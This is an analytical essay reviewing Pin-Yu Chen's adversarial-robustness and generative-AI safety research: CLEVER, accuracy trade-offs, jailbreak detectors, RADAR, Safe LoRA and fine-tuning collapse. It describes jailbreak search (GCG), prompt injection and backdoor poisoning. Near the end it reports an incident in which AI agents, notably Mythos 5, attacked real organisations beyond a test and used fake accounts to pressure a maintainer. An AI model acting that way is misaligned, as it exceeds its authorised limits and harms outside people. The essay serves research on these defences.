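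In one test by Weng and colleagues of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the CLEVER score for 25% of the images was larger than a change an attack had already used to fool the model. A valid bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack. This happened for at most 4% of images with the two other large networks, and Weng and colleagues say that the Inception-v3 errors were fairly small. CLEVER may be a good guide to which of two models is more robust, but it does not certify how robust either one is.

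*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how gradient masking, which hides the slopes that attacks rely on, could make the error very large. Suppose a model first rounds every input to one of 255 levels. This hardly affects its answers, but it makes the model's output flat almost everywhere, so random sampling finds slopes of zero. CLEVER then gives the model an extremely high robustness score, although an attacker only needs to change an input enough to move it to another level. The theory behind CLEVER excludes sudden jumps, but replacing them with very steep slopes satisfies the theory and causes the same problem. Goodfellow also pointed out that rounding inside a computer can flatten slopes by accident, with no warning to the user.

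The CLEVER team replied that October in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which argued that the score is for developers who can see the whole model. Such developers know about the staircase and can ignore it when calculating slopes, by treating the rounded input as the original. The team tested this on an ImageNet classifier with two masking steps, coarser colours and JPEG compression. For the easiest target class, the score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with compression, so masking no longer inflated it.

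The reply answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knew about the masking could remove it. His objection to silent failures still stands, as does his more basic point that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The reply also limits who can use the score, since an outside inspector who sees only part of a model may not know what to remove.

Chen has also worked on true certificates, including the CNN-Cert method. In a 2019 interview for TechTalks' *Robust AI*, he explained that such a certificate applies to a single input, so one can't simply call a model robust or not robust. This is a problem for the six levels, which give the whole model one grade. Inspectors could instead report the share of test inputs with a certificate of a given size, but Chen and Das don't propose this.

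### What robustness costs in accuracy

Chen's early evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict is the benchmark of 18 ImageNet classifiers that he showed at NIST. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked models from 2012 to 2017 and measured how large a change each attack needed. They then fitted a curve to six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel was about

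$$0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})+0.062$$

The formula gives a robustness figure of 0.038 for AlexNet, the oldest model, with 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%. Halving a model's error rate lowers its figure by $0.029\ln 2\approx 0.02$, which is more than half of AlexNet's.

The curve describes a group of models that developers built for accuracy, and doesn't show that better accuracy causes fragility. One small model, MobileNet-0.50-160, had only 59.1% accuracy and was among the easiest to attack. Su and colleagues found that a network's design mattered more than its size. All 18 models are now old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

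More recent evidence still points to a trade-off. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues summarised studies in which models optimised only for accuracy tended to be less robust, while models optimised for robustness could be less accurate and less fair. They say that fully explaining the trade-off is an open research problem, and advise developers to measure accuracy, robustness and fairness together because an improvement in one may hide a loss in another.

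Chen and Liu propose looking for robustness gains that barely reduce accuracy, and for defences that developers can add to a finished model without retraining it. This seems more promising for backdoors than for evasion. Zhao and colleagues' repair slightly raised accuracy when they had 2,500 clean images, though it involves some further training. Developers can add randomised smoothing to any finished classifier, but it makes the classifier slower and less accurate.

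### The NIST taxonomy and the question of adoption

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, also arranges attacks by lifecycle stage, along with the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It includes attacks that Chen and Liu's overview omits, such as prompt injection (planting instructions in the text given to a language model) and attacks that increase a system's energy use or response time. It also has a separate part on generative AI. But it excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. Chen and Das include these, which makes their scheme more useful to a company whose model is failing because its customers have changed.

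The taxonomy also gives no inspection routine or grades. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and their guidance is voluntary. Chen and Das are right that someone needs to fill this gap, and they try to, but their levels have no pass marks, so an organisation can't yet use them to decide.

They present the inspector as a conceptual pipeline and name no organisation that uses it. They suggest that the levels could help two international standards groups, one on trustworthy AI and one on AI safety in road vehicles, but report no decision by either. Inspecting a trained model for backdoors before deployment is an established research topic, and the taxonomy lists several methods that other teams developed. In his 2022 talk, Chen said that IBM had adopted one of his own tools, a black-box attack from 2017, in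 its Watson software.

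## From robustness to the safety and alignment of generative AI

The best-tested parts of Chen's inspector work only on classifiers. But in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, Chen (2026) argues that developers can apply much of what they already know to generative models, which write text or make images. He reasons that many of the new safety problems are older robustness problems in new form, so "we don't (and shouldn't) need to build safety guardrails from scratch".

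Chen pairs adversarial examples with jailbreaks, poisoning and backdoors with biased or malicious instructions, out-of-distribution generalisation with alignment, and model reprogramming with prompt injection. He says the same principles apply on both sides, so researchers can "easily" extend the older methods. Some of these pairings support his claim much better than others.

### How close the pairings are

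Poisoning and malicious instructions are nearly the same thing. A language model's post-training data consist largely of example instructions and answers, and anyone who can insert examples can poison the data much as they would a classifier's. The language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues were backdoor attacks in the ordinary sense. One new complication, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to in *Position*, is that the hidden behaviour is often something developers explicitly train the model not to do.

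A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Like an adversarial example, it is an input to a finished model. Attackers can search for one automatically, much as they search for pixel changes in an evasion attack on an image model. The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model begin its answer with something like "Sure, here's".

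But an adversarial example has to stay close to the original, because if the attacker replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, the classifier is right to change its answer. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, because instructions for a bomb are harmful however the user asks for them. The attacker can therefore write a prompt of any length and kind, so there is no budget $\epsilon$ and no certified radius to prove.

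Researchers can set a limit on how an attacker may change a prompt. Erase-and-Check, a defence that Chen includes in his comparisons, deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains. If the attacker only added a short suffix, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, which the model will probably refuse. The limit excludes attacks that rewrite the whole request as a role-play.

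Model reprogramming means reusing a trained model for a new task without changing its weights. The user learns one transformation $g$ for the inputs and another, $h$, for the outputs:

$$\text{answer}=h\big(f_\theta(g(x))\big)$$

Prompt injection resembles reprogramming mostly in its mechanism, since both give a fixed model a new task through its input. Someone who reprograms a model is normally using it openly and controls both $g$ and $h$. In a typical prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read on someone else's behalf. The resulting action may be one that would be fine if the user had asked for it, such as sending an email. The model therefore has to determine whose instructions to follow, which reprogramming research doesn't address.

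The pairing of out-of-distribution generalisation with alignment is the loosest. Chen uses "alignment" to mean teaching a model the values and principles implicit in its alignment data so that they carry over to new situations. Out-of-distribution generalisation also concerns new situations, but the right answer there is usually settled, since a spam email in Portuguese is still spam. With alignment, people may disagree about what a model should do in a new situation, and the alignment data may fit several sets of values that differ only in such situations. A model could also understand the situation and still act badly, which better recognition of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't fix.

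### Safety as a hypothesis test

Chen uses the term computational safety for the safety problems that can be stated as hypothesis tests, which decide between two claims. For a jailbreak detector, the null hypothesis $H_0$ is that a prompt is legitimate, and the alternative $H_1$ is that it is an attempt to get past the safeguards. The detector calculates a number $s$ from the prompt and chooses $H_1$ if $s$ is above a threshold $\eta$. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more legitimate prompts. Chen's other examples include tests of whether AI made an image, whether a model update damages alignment and whether a developer trained on a particular dataset.

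One jailbreak detector of this kind is Gradient Cuff, by Xiaomeng Hu, Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho. It first flags a prompt if the model refuses it more than half the time. It then adds random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt and estimates how sharply the refusal rate changes. With noise added, the model still answers most ordinary prompts but tends to refuse jailbreaks, so a sharp change counts as evidence of a jailbreak. The developer sets the threshold by deciding how many harmless prompts the detector may block.

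Chen compared eight set-ups, including no defence, on Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, under six kinds of jailbreak. Gradient Cuff greatly reduced successful attacks and left the model about as capable as before. Semantic smoothing, a descendant of randomised smoothing that runs the model on reworded copies of a prompt, reduced them further. However, it more than halved how often GPT-4 rated the model's answers above a reference model's, so the old trade-off between robustness and accuracy reappeared as one between safety and usefulness.

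"Harmful" has no exact meaning, unlike the two claims in textbook hypothesis testing, such as that an average has or hasn't shifted. In *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, the talk on which the paper builds, Chen (2025) said that what is truly harmful depends on how people use the model and where they are. He therefore needs a judge function $J(x,y)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns 0 or 1 in place of the unknown truth.

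The simplest judge looks for words like "Sorry" and counts any answer without them as a successful attack. It misses attacks where the model apologises and then helps, and it counts some harmless answers as successful attacks. A second language model makes a better judge because it can consider context, but it has its own biases and attackers can fool it too.

A defence can look better than it is when it uses the same judge as the evaluation, which Rando and colleagues give as a reason to distrust many evaluations. Suppose 100 jailbreak attempts produce 20 harmful answers, and the judge flags 15 of them. If a developer uses the same judge to filter the model's output, the filter blocks those 15 and the evaluation counts no successful attacks, although five harmful answers still get through. Chen acknowledges that judges are fallible and calls improving them an important topic, but leaves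 it outside his paper. This is a large omission because every error rate in a jailbreak test depends on the judge.

### A detector trained against a paraphraser

Some of the problems Chen studies have a factual answer. One is whether a machine wrote a given text, which researchers know when they generated the text themselves. Detecting AI-written text is therefore a relatively clean test of whether older methods transfer.

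The detector, RADAR, is also by Hu, Chen and Ho (2023). It applies the min-max idea behind adversarial training. A language model paraphrases AI-written text and gets a reward when the detector classifies the result as human writing. The detector then trains on human text, the original AI text and the paraphrases. These steps repeat until the detector stops improving on a separate validation set.

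Chen reports results on four kinds of text, including news-style summaries and English exam essays, with AI versions from eight language models. The paraphraser was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used to train any of the detectors. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher "AI" score than a random human-written one, so guessing would score 0.5.

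| Detector | Original AI text | Paraphrased AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.426 |
| OpenAI's trained detector | 0.900 | 0.627 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.887 | 0.442 |
| DetectGPT | 0.864 | 0.434 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| Rank | 0.755 | 0.461 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.651 |

The log-likelihood detector flags text that a language model finds easy to predict. Paraphrasing lowered the detector's score below 0.5, so it tended to rate the AI text as more human than the human text. Chen writes that every detector except RADAR got worse, but the entropy detector improved from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better than OpenAI's detector.

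RADAR's stable score is good evidence that adversarial training can carry over to a new problem. The method has a small drawback, since four other detectors did better on unparaphrased text. A score of 0.857 also means that RADAR rates the human text as more machine-like in about one in seven pairs of human and machine text, which is far too often to justify accusing a student of cheating.

The experiment also used old models, so it doesn't show how well RADAR detects text from 2026 models, which write much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. No one had trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to fool RADAR, either. A cheat could keep rewriting an essay until RADAR no longer flagged it, which is a harder test than a single paraphrase.

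### Fine-tuning without losing the safeguards

Chen's other main example of transfer concerns fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on its own data. He and his co-authors had already found that this can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues, including Chen (2024), tried to prevent the damage with subspace projection, an established technique from signal processing.

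LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ for some of the model's layers. Safe LoRA checks the correction afterwards. For each layer, it starts with the difference between the chat model's weights and those of the raw model from which the developers made it:

$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

This difference stands for the direction in which alignment moved the weights. The next step is to project the correction onto that direction, using

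$$C=\frac{VV^{T}}{\|V\|_F}$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. If $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$ point in similar directions, with a cosine of at least some threshold $\tau$, the correction stays as it is. Otherwise $C\,\Delta W$ replaces it.

For example, let the alignment direction be $(1,0)$ and the threshold 0.35. A correction of $(3,4)$ has the projection $(3,0)$ and a cosine of $3/5=0.6$, so it stays. A correction of $(1,4)$ has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{17}\approx 0.24$, so its projection $(1,0)$ replaces it. In a real layer, $V$ is a large matrix that covers many directions. The formula for $C$ is a fast approximation, which changes the size of the correction as well as its direction.

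Hsu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with three sets of fine-tuning data. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5, and a keyword rule counted the answers that contained no refusal. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.06, and 3% of its answers contained no refusal.

| Fine-tuning data | Score, LoRA | Score, Safe LoRA | No refusal, LoRA | No refusal, Safe LoRA |
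|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 | 45% | 9% |
| About 50,000 harmless instructions | 2.25 | 1.09 | 87% | 7% |

The first row is the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer in that test, and the resulting model closely matched the original in both safety and general ability. They would have seen much the same result if Safe LoRA had simply undone the fine-tuning, which contained nothing worth keeping.

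The dialogue test is harder because the model has to keep what it learned about summarising. Its summaries scored 34% before fine-tuning, 50.7% after ordinary LoRA and 49.8% after Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA kept about 95% of the improvement and removed most of the harm. It changed only 7 layers, about 11% of the total.

The third row also shows how much the result depends on the judge. By the keyword rule, harmless instructions did nearly as much damage as purely harmful ones (87% against 96%), but GPT-4's average scores were very different (2.25 against 4.66). Many of the answers without a refusal presumably weren't very harmful.

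Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were less clear. With the mixed data, Safe LoRA lowered the score from 1.65 to 1.27, but a simpler method, adding some examples of safe behaviour to the training data, lowered it to 1.24. Safe LoRA also had to project about 35% of the layers. The experiments in *SafeMERGE* (2025), which extend the method to Llama-3.1 and two generations of Qwen, involved searching for the right threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. Safe LoRA needs no data to run, but choosing the threshold well requires testing for harm.

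It is also unclear whether a fixed direction can represent safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that fine-tuning can start by avoiding the weights that matter for safety and then curve towards them. Under its conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long multiplies it by 16. The paper criticises projection methods for dealing only with the start of this process. This criticism applies less directly to Safe LoRA, which projects the finished correction, but it still assumes that the difference between two released models captures what needs protecting.

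Hsiung, Chen and colleagues studied the role of alignment data in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. They found that safeguards weaken more when the alignment data resemble the later fine-tuning data. Less similar data reduced harmfulness by up to about 10%. As with Verma and colleagues' backdoor repair, an early choice affects a later stage, but this finding is harder to act on because a developer who releases a model rarely knows what its customers will train it on.

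Similarity may be only part of the explanation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models can lose their safeguards even when the fine-tuning data contain no examples that conflict with safety training. According to the paper, the model still represents a request as dangerous internally, but fine-tuning disrupts the later step that turns this representation into a refusal. If that is right, choosing better data will only partly prevent the loss of safeguards.

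### Does the older toolbox still work?

Rando and colleagues, at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. The 2026 version of their paper is subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They write that after a decade of research, even robustness to small changes in an image is largely unsolved, and that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

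Much of their case is about how much freedom attackers have. Letting an attacker fine-tune an image classifier would have been a pointless test, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong. But an attacker who wants dangerous information from a language model may well have its weights and can fine-tune the safeguards away. Automatic search has also become less reliable. It found more damaging inputs for image classifiers than people could, but Rando and colleagues reported that human experts were still better at finding jailbreaks. Developers who can't search for the strongest attacks can't train against them either. Published defences generally do much worse against adaptive attacks than their original evaluations suggested.

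Rando and colleagues consider the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples, because a classifier has to give the right answer to every image while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and combine the responses afterwards. They also accept that layers of filters have clearly protected users, but say that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

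The two positions are closer than they look, because Chen mostly claims that old methods give developers a quick start, while Rando and colleagues ask whether those methods lead to security against a capable attacker. RADAR and Safe LoRA support Chen's claim, but neither experiment tests security against such an attacker. Hsu and colleagues themselves warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find a way round it. Chen's word "easily" doesn't hold up, because methods borrowed from an unsolved problem are likely to bring its difficulties with them.

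### Safety, security and a model nobody attacked

Both sides of that dispute assume an attacker. Whether AI safety must also assume one depends partly on how people distinguish safety from security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which Chen co-wrote, first distinguishes them by what needs protecting. Safety means preventing a system from harming the world around it, while security means protecting the system from malicious people. Their methods usually differ too. Safety researchers often estimate how frequently accidents happen, but a fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses can occur every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it.

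Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. The two ways of drawing the distinction usually give the same result. Under both, an attacker taking over a self-driving car and crashing it is a security failure that leads to a safety failure.

The two accounts of safety and security can differ when someone simply asks a model without safeguards to write malware, and it does. Under Qi and colleagues' distinction, this is mainly a safety problem because nobody has attacked the system and the harm is to others. Lin and colleagues' emphasis on malicious intent points towards security, although their formal definition requires an attack on the AI system itself. Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues mention users who trick a chatbot out of curiosity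 or for fun.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 is a safety failure by either standard. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations outside the test. MLex reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) that the agents included models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

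In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had authorised the attempt, but AISI (2026) explained in a follow-up that October that it caused no real-world harm.

In the follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

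This is difficult to describe with a threat model. The evaluators had asked for hacking, but no outsider had poisoned the data, planted a trigger or written a jailbreak, so a jailbreak detector would have been right to pass the prompt. Among Chen's pairings, only the one between out-of-distribution generalisation and alignment seems relevant, and it fits poorly. A spam filter fails on Portuguese email because it doesn't recognise the spam, whereas Mythos 5 attacked even though it could often recognise the harm when asked.

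Chen's definition of AI safety does cover the incident, because it doesn't require an attacker. In his April 2025 talk, he defined AI safety as research on the "operational risks and challenges associated with social and technology robustness", with the aim of preventing harm before a model reaches the public. Computational safety was meant to cover only the problems that researchers can state as tests. Researchers could add a test of whether an agent's next action is within its authority, but the judge would need to know which systems and people belong to the exercise, and the model's own account of that was unreliable.

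Worst-case testing doesn't need a real attacker either. Chen describes adversarial learning as using a "virtual adversary" to look for a system's weaknesses, and that adversary could also search for ordinary situations in which an agent oversteps its instructions. The simulated replays were a small step toward this. Chen's 2026 paper doesn't include such a search, and it lists the safety of AI agents among its open challenges.
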